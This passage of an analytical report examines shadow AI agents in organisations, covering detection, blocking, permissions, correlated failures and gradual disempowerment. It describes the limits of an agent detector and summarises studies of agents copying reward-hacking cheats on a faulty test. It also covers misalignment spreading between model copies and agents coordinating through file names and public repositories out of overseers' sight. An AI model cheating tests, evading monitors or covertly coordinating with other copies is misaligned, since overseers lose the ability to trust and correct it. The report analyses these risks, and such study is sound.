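Name matching found nothing because the synthetic agents had no product name. The behavioural rules flagged programs that had an encrypted connection and had also opened a command window. They caught most of the agents, but also all three twins and a routine software installation. On the researchers' own computer, the broader rule flagged a real coding agent, but also a code editor and Windows' own desktop program.

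Agent Detector first identifies the remote service by comparing a program's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It then checks whether the program runs commands, how it is configured and what else is on the machine. One of the Python agents and its twin did the same things at the same times, but the detector flagged only the agent because only the agent connected to an AI provider.

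Precision matters because the detector shows employees a notice they have to acknowledge. If a rule interrupted programmers every time they installed a package, they would soon learn to click without reading.

### How far to trust the detector

The perfect score overstates the evidence for the detector. Zero false alarms on only nine harmless workloads is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as one in three. Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector after earlier versions failed on five of the cases, so for those five the result shows only that the corrections worked. The detector found two of the 12 agents in only three out of five runs. When the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11 agents.

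Timing was a bigger weakness of the detector. In the main test, it scanned within seconds of each agent's start. In everyday use it would scan once an hour, but some of the information that links a connection to an AI service lasts only minutes. When the researchers scanned for one intermittently active agent at 40 random moments, they found it 15 times.

Repeated scans can make up for bad timing. If each scan had the same 15-in-40 chance of success and the scans were independent, ten of them would miss that agent less than 1 per cent of the time. Real scans aren't fully independent, and employees' agents may be idle for most of the day, so the real miss rate would be higher. Repetition doesn't help with agents the detector can't recognise. Canale and Soulis ran three further agents under conditions that tested the detector's known limits, and it missed all three. The detector can find a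 known product that isn't running from installation records, settings and usage history. It can catch a home-made agent only while that agent is running, visible to the detector and using a model service it can identify. An empty scan report therefore doesn't show that a computer has no agents.

Canale and Soulis compared the detector with only two simple behavioural rules, and a more elaborate rule might separate agents from other software by the timing of their traffic. Their test on one workstation also cannot show what share of a company's agents the detector would find, so they propose a trial on real employees' computers to measure this.

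Even so, the result is fairly encouraging for detecting agents installed by the employees this report is mostly about, who want to save time and don't try to hide what they install. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, so running one every hour is practical. Finding agents is also the first step towards raising the removal rate δ.

### Does blocking work?

Only one of the 27 Australian organisations reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly. The blocking may have worked, or staff may have moved to their own phones, where the company couldn't see them. Several managers at other organisations gave that risk as their reason for not imposing a ban. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found considerable scepticism about blocking in general, though every organisation had blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government advice.

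Employees can get around a block on AI tools by using their private phones, but this is easier with chatbots than with agents. An employee can type a question to a chatbot on any device. An agent is useful because it can reach the shared drive and the work mailbox, and it loses that access on a private phone unless the employer lets private devices connect. Blocking might therefore work better against agents than it did against chatbots, but nobody has tested this.

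The best-known quantitative claim against bans comes from a model by Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*. They conclude that prohibition leaves the remaining risk close to where it started, and Canale and Soulis quote this as a finding. The model describes five levels of maturity, from a bare ban to full technical oversight. One of its main outputs is the share of the safeguards in existing AI frameworks that an employer can't enforce when staff use personal accounts. With c for the number of technical controls in place, out of seven kinds, the formula is:

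gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × c/7)

Bello and Hastings set c to zero at the ban level because their model treats a ban as a written policy with nothing to enforce it. The gap therefore has to stay at its starting value of 0.77. If the company also filtered web traffic to keep staff off AI sites, c would be 1 and the gap would fall to 0.67. With all seven controls, the gap falls to 0.08.

Bello and Hastings assume, as their starting value, that only a quarter of the frameworks' coverage remains enforceable on personal accounts. They varied this between 15 and 40 per cent and found that more controls always reduced the gap, but the formula guarantees that result. They say that the model is not empirical and shows only the direction of effects. It is a reasonable way to explain why an unenforced rule achieves little, but it doesn't show that blocking fails.

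### Monitoring and approved tools

Most of the Australian organisations relied more on monitoring than on blocking. Managers told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that monitoring let them see demand for new tools and talk to staff before anything went wrong. Several used security software that reports which AI sites people visit and what they upload. One manager said such software worked only "to some extent".

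Monitoring of this kind restores part of the inventory and part of the record, but it helps much less with bad output. Bello and Hastings give the example of a lawyer who filed a court brief in 2023 citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Nothing confidential had left the firm, so software that looks for leaks would not have flagged the brief, and someone had to look up the cases to find the error.

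Detecting unapproved agents also means monitoring employees. Canale and Soulis designed their detector never to read prompts or documents, but they acknowledge that its hourly findings form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. In France, an employer must tell staff about such a tool before using it, and one with at least 50 employees must first consult the works council. The researchers chose a visible notice over silent surveillance, reasoning that most people use unapproved agents in good faith, often without knowing that a policy exists. They haven't tested whether the notice changes employees' behaviour.

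The other common remedy in Australia was to provide an approved alternative, usually Microsoft Copilot. One manager told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that staff would find tools for themselves if the company didn't provide any. Some organisations restricted public chatbots only once the replacement was ready. Managers thought this reduced the risk, but staff kept using unapproved tools alongside the official one, particularly where they found it less capable. None of the organisations reported a before-and-after measurement.

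Canale and Soulis quote figures from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, in which 70 per cent of people who used AI at work used free public tools and 42 per cent used tools from their employer. These add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent must have used both.

A survey of American healthcare staff suggests some reasons why employees use unapproved AI. It was run by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells reference software to hospitals and so has an interest in the answer. Among users with more than five years' experience, 42 per cent wanted to work faster, 29 per cent were curious or experimenting, and 23 per cent said the unapproved tool did things that the approved ones couldn't. A better official tool might win over the last group and many of those who wanted to work faster, but it would do less about curiosity. The percentages are based on few people, because only 17 per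 cent of the 518 staff surveyed, about 88, admitted to using an unauthorised tool.

Community Bank's customer data leaked even though the bank already had an approved tool. Organisations still have good reason to provide approved tools, because when employees use them, the organisation has a contract with the supplier, a log and someone to call. It is not known how much providing approved tools reduces unsanctioned use.

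### Limiting what an agent can reach

Unlike the other remedies, limited permissions work on agents nobody has found. If the analyst can't delete files on the shared drive, neither can her agent. Bello and Hastings make the same point about data. Restricting access doesn't control anyone's personal AI account, but it reduces the amount of valuable information people can paste into one.

The Australian interviews offer some support for restricting access, since some managers believed that tight controls had protected their most sensitive systems. But at one organisation, administrators could "install anything". Restricting access protects least when the person running the agent needs wide access to do her job.

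Permissions also can't allow a task while blocking its misuse. The colleague who lets his agent write to brokers needs permission to write to them himself. The firm could require a second person to approve any email that contains a claims total. This would have caught the wrong figure, but it would also delay emails with correct totals. None of the studies here measures how much harm tighter permissions prevent or how much work they delay.

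Researchers have also proposed giving each agent its own identity, so that logs would show which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what authority. With such identities, the insurer's investigator would have known at once that a program wrote the email, and IT could have cancelled the agent's access without affecting the colleague's. Canale and Soulis object that such schemes work only for agents that carry an identifier or run on a system that keeps logs, and that unsanctioned agents do neither.

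That objection is weaker for commercial products. If suppliers built their agents to declare themselves by default, employees who weren't trying to hide anything would leave the declaration on, and detection would become far more reliable. Home-made agents would remain a problem, and the broker's firm would also have to recognise the same kind of identifier to tell that an agent had written to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on, and notes that an organisation's authority stops where its agents start dealing with other people's agents.

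### What happened to 27 shadow systems after discovery

An organisation that finds an unapproved system still has to decide what to do with it. Canale and Soulis cite a study that traced what organisations did after finding 27 shadow IT systems. The systems were conventional software, such as a customer database at a bank and a program for routing recycling trucks, and the researchers learned about them from interviews in 2015 and 2016.

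The organisations phased out four systems, replaced 11 and kept the other 12, almost half of the total. Of the 12 they kept, the IT department took over four and the original business unit continued to run eight.

Systems tended to be discontinued when they had technical faults and also depended heavily on particular people, such as an outside consultant or the one employee who understood the code. Systems that worked well usually survived, as did those in wide use across an organisation. Only two of the eight widely used systems were discontinued, because so many people and other programs relied on the rest.

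An insurer that finds five unsanctioned agents in the first month can probably remove them easily. If it finds them after two years, when three departments plan their week around the agents' Monday report, it may have to keep them and try to bring them under control. Adopting an unsanctioned system can restore oversight if somebody documents it, limits its access and monitors what it does, but only adding it to an official list achieves much less.

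How managers treated the person who had built the system also affected how its replacement went. At one company, an employee had written an unreliable planning database that only he understood. His managers involved him in building its replacement, and he willingly contributed what he knew. Where business units and IT distrusted each other, replacement could resemble a hostile takeover.

The study can't show how often any of this happens. The interviewees chose cases they considered especially revealing, all from organisations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland, and every system in the study had been discovered. Systems that nobody found may have been smaller, better hidden or less troublesome.

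### What an organisation can undo

An organisation can start to recover three of the five parts of oversight as soon as it tries. It can build an inventory, name someone responsible for each agent, and cut off the agents it doesn't want. The inventory will have gaps, for the reasons the detector test showed, and keeping it current is a permanent expense.

Stopping an agent is technically easy once somebody has found it and everything it set up, but the organisation then has to get the agent's work done another way. If the analyst's team still knows how to compile the Monday report by hand, this takes a morning a week. If the people who knew how have left, the insurer has to work out the procedure again while claims keep arriving, and a manager may decide to leave the agent running a little longer.

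Errors can be corrected if the original data survive. To check six months of Monday reports, somebody would have to redo 26 mornings of copying, or about 13 working days. That is manageable for one report, but it would be much harder for a company with hundreds of agents and no idea which of them had made mistakes, since it would have little basis for choosing what to check. Correcting a spreadsheet also doesn't undo what people did with the old one, such as the policy the broker's client has already signed.

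An organisation can recover only part of the record of past actions, because logs don't cover the period before logging was switched on. Some evidence may survive in sent emails or in the employee's own account with the AI provider. One Australian manager worried that customer data pasted into ChatGPT would stay in the user's chat history. That history could also be the best surviving record of what the employee asked and what the model answered, and the employer will probably need the employee's help to see it. This is a practical argument for the amnesties that some writers on shadow AI recommend, under which staff can declare their tools without punishment. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that very little of this advice rests on evidence from real organisations.

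Without such records, an organisation may never be able to reconstruct a particular decision. The supplier may have replaced the model, the employee may have rewritten the instructions several times, and the same question may no longer get the same answer. If the organisation starts keeping records now, it can give a regulator good evidence about next year's decisions, but it will still have to admit that it doesn't know how last year's were made.

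An employer can't take back information that has reached somebody else. Community Bank could at least ask its supplier to delete the customer file, but an employer that doesn't know where its data went can't make that request.

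## How many separate deployments could fail together

An insurer, bank or water company that has lost track of five AI agents has a local problem. The fifth condition for the distributed route to lead to loss of control is that many such deployments fail together. This could happen because the agents share a fault or act on one another.

### A million small risks

Suppose people are running a million unsanctioned agents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing seriously this year. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, the chance of at least one is:

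1 − (1 − p)^n

If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure in a year, and agents fail independently, the chance that a million agents all get through the year safely is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent. That leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious failure. With ten million agents, that chance is above 99.99 per cent.

A serious failure somewhere therefore becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, but the failure gets no bigger, because an agent can do only what its permissions allow. If the insurance analyst's agent fails, it might email out every claims file she can open, but it can't access another insurer's files. The chance that ten or more of the million agents fail in the same year is about one in nine million, and even those ten would probably do unrelated damage in different places.

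Some agents might have permissions that are dangerous on their own, such as the ability to open valves at a chemical plant. More such agents would make a disaster more likely, but each disaster would still come from a single deployment.

### Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure is engineers' term for many systems failing at once because they share a component or a fault. Suppose a company has a thousand agents and each fails on 1 per cent of days. The chance that at least 100 fail on the same day depends almost entirely on whether their failures share a cause.

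| Reason for the failures | Average number of agents failing per day | Chance that at least 100 fail on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails independently | 10 | Less than 10^−60 |
| One failure in 20 comes from a fault that disables every agent | 10 | About 0.05%, or one day in 2,000 |
| Every failure comes from a fault that disables every agent | 10 | 1%, or one day in 100 |

With a probability below 10^−60, independent agents will, for practical purposes, never fail in such numbers. If there is even a small element of shared failure, this no longer holds. The average failure rate is the same in all three cases, so a company that tracks only that rate can't tell which case it is in.

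In the last case, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100. Managers may therefore tolerate unapproved AI because they have seen no harm, even when the deployments share a fault.

The effect of a shared fault also depends on what the agents do when they fail. If they all stop, reports are late and people have to do the work themselves, if they still can. If they all keep running and send files to the wrong people, the damage may be impossible to undo.

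### Shared models, connectors and updates

Agents at different companies often rely on the same technology. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agent products available at the end of 2025. Almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, and 20 supported MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Staufer, Feng and colleagues warn that an outage, a price change or a less safe version of a model could affect many products at once. Nine products let customers choose between model providers, which helps during an outage if someone has prepared the switch beforehand.

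Sharing a standard is less risky than sharing a program. Two companies whose agents both use MCP may run different connectors written by different people, and a bug in one affects only those who installed it. A flaw in the standard would affect far more agents.

Automatic updates can change many agents on the same day, as when the tampered release of the coding assistant Cline installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers within hours. A less harmful example is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where an OpenClaw agent fetches an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and works through it step by step. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports six changes to the site's instructions over 40 days. After the site redesigned the file in early March, daily posts halved. Limits on how often agents could post took effect at once, but agents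 ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in the file. Whoever controls such a file can change the behaviour of agents belonging to thousands of unconnected users.

Using the same model can also lead agents to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. They then estimated how many independent forecasters the group was worth:

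effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of independent agents is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always fail on the same questions. The correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number stays below 1.43 at this correlation. Mixing different models reduced the correlation to 0.40 and raised the effective number to about 2.2.

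Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to a late stage of training that teaches models to give answers people prefer. They tested the models with questions about popular misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on office work. The result still matters for the insurer whose claims team relies on a check by the finance team's agent. If both teams use the same model, the finance agent may well approve the claims agent's mistake.

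Deployments that use models from different companies may still fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

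These figures partly reflect the questions asked. If an event that sensible forecasters consider unlikely happens, they will all be wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that two unrelated models will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts if both fail hard questions and pass easy ones. Excess agreement therefore depends on how the researcher assumes independent models would behave. But a company whose agents all misread the same difficult spreadsheet has much the same problem whether the cause is the spreadsheet's difficulty or the models' similarity.

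Agents that share a weakness may also fail at different times. Every copy of a model might misread a certain kind of table, but one insurer will receive such a table in March and another in October. Their agents would fail together if, for example, a tax authority changed a form or a criminal sent the same malicious email to a million inboxes.

### Cheating in teams of agents

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments, recording the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it took part in.

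Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests. One test accepted only a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong answer. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

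In most of the experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' programs, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

| What the agent had encountered | Share that cheated | Comparison group | Share that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, then a new problem | 70% | An empty record earlier, then a new problem | 32% |
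| Notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, then a new problem | 39% | Notes from an agent that had seen an empty record, then a new problem | 32% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Having an AI reviewer reject almost every cheat gave limited protection, as 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

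Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may work as permission, and the record also shows agents a cheat that works. The evidence supports both. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a note that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, so the label matters. But most agents still copied, and the record showed them a working cheat in both cases.

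In the networks, each agent could see the programs of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but it reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat. The gap between 44 and 2 per cent may overstate the effect of having a cheating neighbour, because Vaid planted only the first cheater, and agents in the same network may have cheated partly because they faced the same tempting problem. The experiments that changed only the record are stronger evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

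The results also depend heavily on the model. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

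### From one team to many firms

Vaid's agents worked on the same problem and read the same record. The analyst's five agents are in a similar position if they all save their work to one shared drive, so one agent's bad shortcut could spread through her team. An agent at another insurer may use the same model, but it can't open that drive. The experiments show what can happen when agents see each other's work, but not how often agents in different firms do.

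They do suggest that the effect may weaken when it passes from one agent to another, because most of the extra cheating disappeared when a fresh agent received only written notes from its predecessor. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with ideas. In its experiments, six agents worked as a programming team, and one had a prompt that made it promote a cause, such as the welfare of whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers had refined these prompts over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best.

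Harmful causes generally spread less readily than harmless ones. Three of the models tested adopted the cause of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the idea on. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to adopting a cause. An employee who sets up an agent informally is unlikely to write such a warning, but the makers of agent software could include one by default.

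Faults can also spread between companies. Agents read public code, web pages and emails from outsiders, and OpenClaw users install skills that strangers have written. An employee who changes jobs may take a faulty set-up with her. Nobody has measured how much bad behaviour spreads in these ways.

### How many agents were on Moltbook

Moltbook offers some evidence because it brought together agents with thousands of different owners. The site opened in late January 2026 and Meta bought it in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

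The 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed early on were only registrations. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, explains that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. People could also pose as agents and post. Fortune (2026) quoted a Wiz researcher as saying that the site had no way to tell an AI agent from a human with a script.

| Number | What it counts | Source |
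|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | Registered agents in the site's early days | Wiz |
| About 17,000 | People who owned those agents | Wiz |
| More than 200,000 | Agents that the site itself later described as "human-verified" | Wilson and colleagues |
| 120,811 | Accounts that posted between 27 January and 9 March | Zerhoudi and colleagues |

To verify an account, a person confirms it by email and with a post on X. This shows that somebody vouches for the account, but not that an AI writes its posts.

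*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) estimated how many Moltbook accounts ran by themselves. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so accounts that run by themselves should post at regular intervals. Li measured how much the gaps between posts varied for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li classed the 15 per cent with regular gaps as autonomous, and took the highly irregular gaps of another 55 per cent as a sign of human prompting. The rest were unclear. None of the six episodes that made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding a religion, began with a clearly autonomous account.

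Li's 55 per cent may be too high, because irregular timing can come from a script as well as a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents had irregular timing, but many of their posts and comments came less than a second apart, which points to a program running in bursts.

### What the agents on Moltbook did

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts for language that might prompt another agent to act, and found it in 18.4 per cent. These posts drew more replies warning against risky behaviour than other posts did. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of norm enforcement, in which agents discourage one another from unsafe actions without a human moderator.

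Both findings rest on lists of keywords. A single word such as "use", "run" or "should" put a post in the first group, so a remark that agents should be kind would count. Manik and Wang also did not know whether any agent carried out an instruction or held back because of a warning.

The agents had little real conversation through which norms could become established. In 85.6 per cent of the threads that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, no reply received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented on their own posts. When one agent responded to another, the other replied back only 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Nearly two-thirds of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. A warning in such a thread may be little more than a stock phrase that the model produces whenever it reads a command.

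Wilson and colleagues ran 13 of their own agents on the site for a week and varied the agents' settings. The file describing an agent's personality made the largest difference, with average message length ranging from 9 to 261 words. They measured style and choice of topic, not dangerous behaviour, but the result suggests that an agent's owner shapes it more than the choice of model does.

Moltbook therefore provides little evidence that agents left together will develop common aims. It is also only weak evidence that they won't, because its agents had no shared task and little to gain from co-operating. The agents in Vaid's teams, by contrast, had both a common problem and a reason to copy.

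### Misbehaviour that spreads during use

Unsanctioned deployment gives AI systems opportunities to do harm, but active loss of control also requires that the systems tend to use them. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research has described one way this tendency could arise after a model has passed its safety tests. Its argument concerns misalignment, which means that an AI pursues goals its developers and users don't want.

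Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how a harmful goal could spread between copies of a model without changes to its trained parameters. The model behaves well almost all the time, but in some rare situation, perhaps an unusually ambitious task, one copy starts to pursue a harmful goal. Tests before release miss this because they never include that situation. The copy then leaves traces of the goal in shared code, a memory file or a public web page, and other copies that read these traces behave in the same way. A long-term goal is especially likely to spread, since more copies working towards it make success more likely.

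The example given is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research thought a serious version of the scenario was quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but it expected these obstacles to disappear. The most dangerous version takes place inside an AI company, where a copy of the model might tamper with the servers that run all the other copies, whereas an agent on an insurance analyst's laptop has no access to those servers.

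Agents have since copied each other's misconduct outside an experiment designed to study it. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during security testing that OpenAI ran with its monitoring switched off. The agents left messages for one another in file names, and one agent, in its written reasoning, gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how strong the influence was.

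Anderson also points out that copies don't have to communicate to fail together. If something on a popular website makes a model misbehave, every copy that reads the page may misbehave in the same way. This kind of common-cause failure could affect agents at firms that have no contact with each other if the agents use similar models and read the same material, as many unsanctioned agents probably do.

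### Ability that comes from many agents

An agent that tends to misbehave can do only limited damage if it can't evade people's attempts to stop it, and an everyday office agent may lack that ability. Researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested that groups of agents could have abilities their members lack. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that pass work to each other. They define AGI as AI that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that it will arrive as a single system.

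Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the job, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses the trends. No single agent could have produced the report. If millions of agents could find and hire one another in this way, the network might be able to do far more than any system a laboratory had tested. There might be no clear moment when it became generally capable, so people might not notice.

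Tomašev and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about a future network and offer no experiment to support it. The hypothesis depends on agents discovering each other's skills and delegating work with little overhead. A thousand agents that each prepare a Monday report for a different insurer don't form such a network, however capable each one is. Even close co-operation may add less than expected. Anderson cites a test by Anthropic in which a co-ordinated group of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text, though Anderson thinks co-ordination would help more in a real attack.

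### Barriers between firms and correction from the centre

The separation between firms makes it harder for misbehaviour to spread from agent to agent through an industry. An agent at one insurer has its own owner and instructions, credentials only for that insurer's systems, and usually no way to contact an agent at a rival firm. Misbehaviour would have to cross many such gaps, and the experiments with notes and with indirect contact suggest that it often fades at the first one.

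This is a strong argument against contagion, but a weaker one against common-cause failures. The supplier delivers a faulty update to both insurers, so the fault doesn't have to spread from one to the other. The faulty agent then uses each company's own credentials to get access.

The barriers can also have gaps. According to Anderson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to co-ordinate across test runs that were supposed to be independent. An employer that blocks traffic between its agents and a rival's might not stop them reading from and writing to the same public site.

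Boundaries between firms also make it harder to respond. If an insurer's agents and a broker's agents are exchanging harmful messages, the insurer can switch off only its own. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes between agents under one organisation's control, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents in open environments where nobody is in charge. Unsanctioned agents that deal with outsiders are in an open environment even if their employers have signed agreements with each other, because those agreements don't cover agents the employers don't know about.

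A shared provider can withdraw a faulty model, block a malicious instruction or cancel stolen access keys for all its customers at once, including those who never told their employers they were using it. Staufer and colleagues add that having only a few underlying models makes testing easier because evaluators can concentrate on them.

One mistake exposed every account on Moltbook. Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's main database, which held access keys for all 1.5 million registered agents. But the site could also go offline, cancel every key and make owners log in again, which it did over about 44 hours. Li found that four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments before the site intervened, and 0.5 per cent afterwards.

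Central correction by a model provider has limits. The provider has to recognise the problem, and to anyone outside an insurer, a wrong claims figure looks much like a right one. The provider also can't correct an agent that runs on a local model. If it suspends a model that thousands of firms rely on, it stops the useful agents as well as the faulty ones, and firms that have forgotten how to do the work by hand all lose their agents on the same day.

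## Whether many small delegations could leave people without influence

The failures described so far begin with an agent doing something wrong, such as misquoting a claim or copying a teammate's cheat. In gradual disempowerment, people could lose influence even if every agent did its job well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument and contrasts it with the abrupt takeovers that most writing on AI risk describes. If this argument is right, people could suffer a loss that nobody can reverse, which is the last condition of the distributed route, without any dramatic failure.

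### The argument step by step

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by an organisation that gives careers advice, restates the argument as six claims, which run roughly as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly serve human interests.
2. Voting and consumer choice help to keep them that way, and so does their need for human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well.
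4. AI may take over key roles partly because it follows its instructions more ruthlessly than people would.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could lose influence over all of these systems, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument rests mostly on institutions' need for people. An insurer needs staff, who can resign, and customers, who need wages to pay their premiums. A government needs taxes from people's work, officials to run its programmes and soldiers who will obey orders. Both therefore have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, whatever their leaders would prefer. Kulveit and colleagues call this protection implicit, unlike explicit controls such as voting.

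AI could remove the implicit protection without anyone repealing a law. A government that raises most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits loses little revenue when its citizens are too ill or poorly educated to work. Something similar could happen in culture. Beliefs that stop their followers from working or raising children have so far tended to die out with them. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, harmful beliefs could keep spreading however badly their followers fare.

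Competition gives organisations a reason to delegate decisions to AI even if their leaders have doubts. Suppose one insurer lets AI change its prices within seconds, while a rival requires a committee to approve each change. The first will often have the better price, and the second will have to drop its committee or lose customers. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI's strategy and then sees the share price collapse.

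Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. For example, people might ask the government for a law to protect their jobs, but by then the companies that replaced their staff will have more money to lobby against it and to pay for media that present the change as progress.

Institutions need people's work, but it is unclear how much of their good behaviour comes from that need. Countries with large oil revenues offer a partial test, because their governments depend less on taxing citizens' labour. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Well-established institutions can apparently survive for decades when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens' work. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and run its ministries, and the argument is about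 a world in which it would not.

The first claim is also disputable. The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that such models assume a society that works well enough to notice and correct its mistakes. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less influence to lose but are also less likely to notice losing it.

### Why no AI has to seek power

The insurer's pricing system does exactly what the company wants, hides nothing, and would shut down if anyone told it to. Even if every AI system in the economy behaved this way, people's influence could still decline, because the decline comes from the combined effect of many decisions to replace people, each of which benefits the organisation that makes it.

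This makes it hard to decide whether the systems are misaligned. The pricing system is aligned if alignment means doing what its owner wants without causing obvious harm, but probably not if it also means protecting people's long-term interests across society. Kulveit's supporters and critics disagree partly because they often mean different things by "alignment".

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a catastrophe that could begin without hostile machines. He argued that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A police force can test many ways of reducing reported crime, but it is harder to test which ones reduce actual crime. AI would make this kind of search far more powerful, so organisations' ability to reach measurable targets would improve much faster than their ability to achieve what the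 targets stand for. The police force might eventually lower its figures by suppressing complaints.

At first people could fix the targets as they noticed problems. Christiano expects the fixes to become too complicated for human reasoning, so people would need AI to devise them. That AI would also be working towards something measurable. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", many people really would be getting richer, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

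His essay adds to the argument about dependence by explaining why people might not notice their influence shrinking, since the figures they would check are the ones that AI is improving. It also describes how the slow failure could become a sudden one. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as that served their interests. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, a war or a serious cyberattack could set off such a failure, and the influence-seeking systems would stop co-operating. This account of sudden failure depends on some AI seeking power, an assumption that Kulveit and colleagues avoid.

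### Damage that builds up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies the distinction between decisive and accumulative harm to existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller disruptions could weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated news has ruined public debate, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Each problem seems manageable on its own. Then a cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises fail to co-operate.

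Her account needs a trigger and ends in ruin, whereas Kulveit's could end with people living comfortably but having no say. Hers also covers a wider range of harms, including surveillance and crime, so it doesn't depend on AI replacing human labour in general.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

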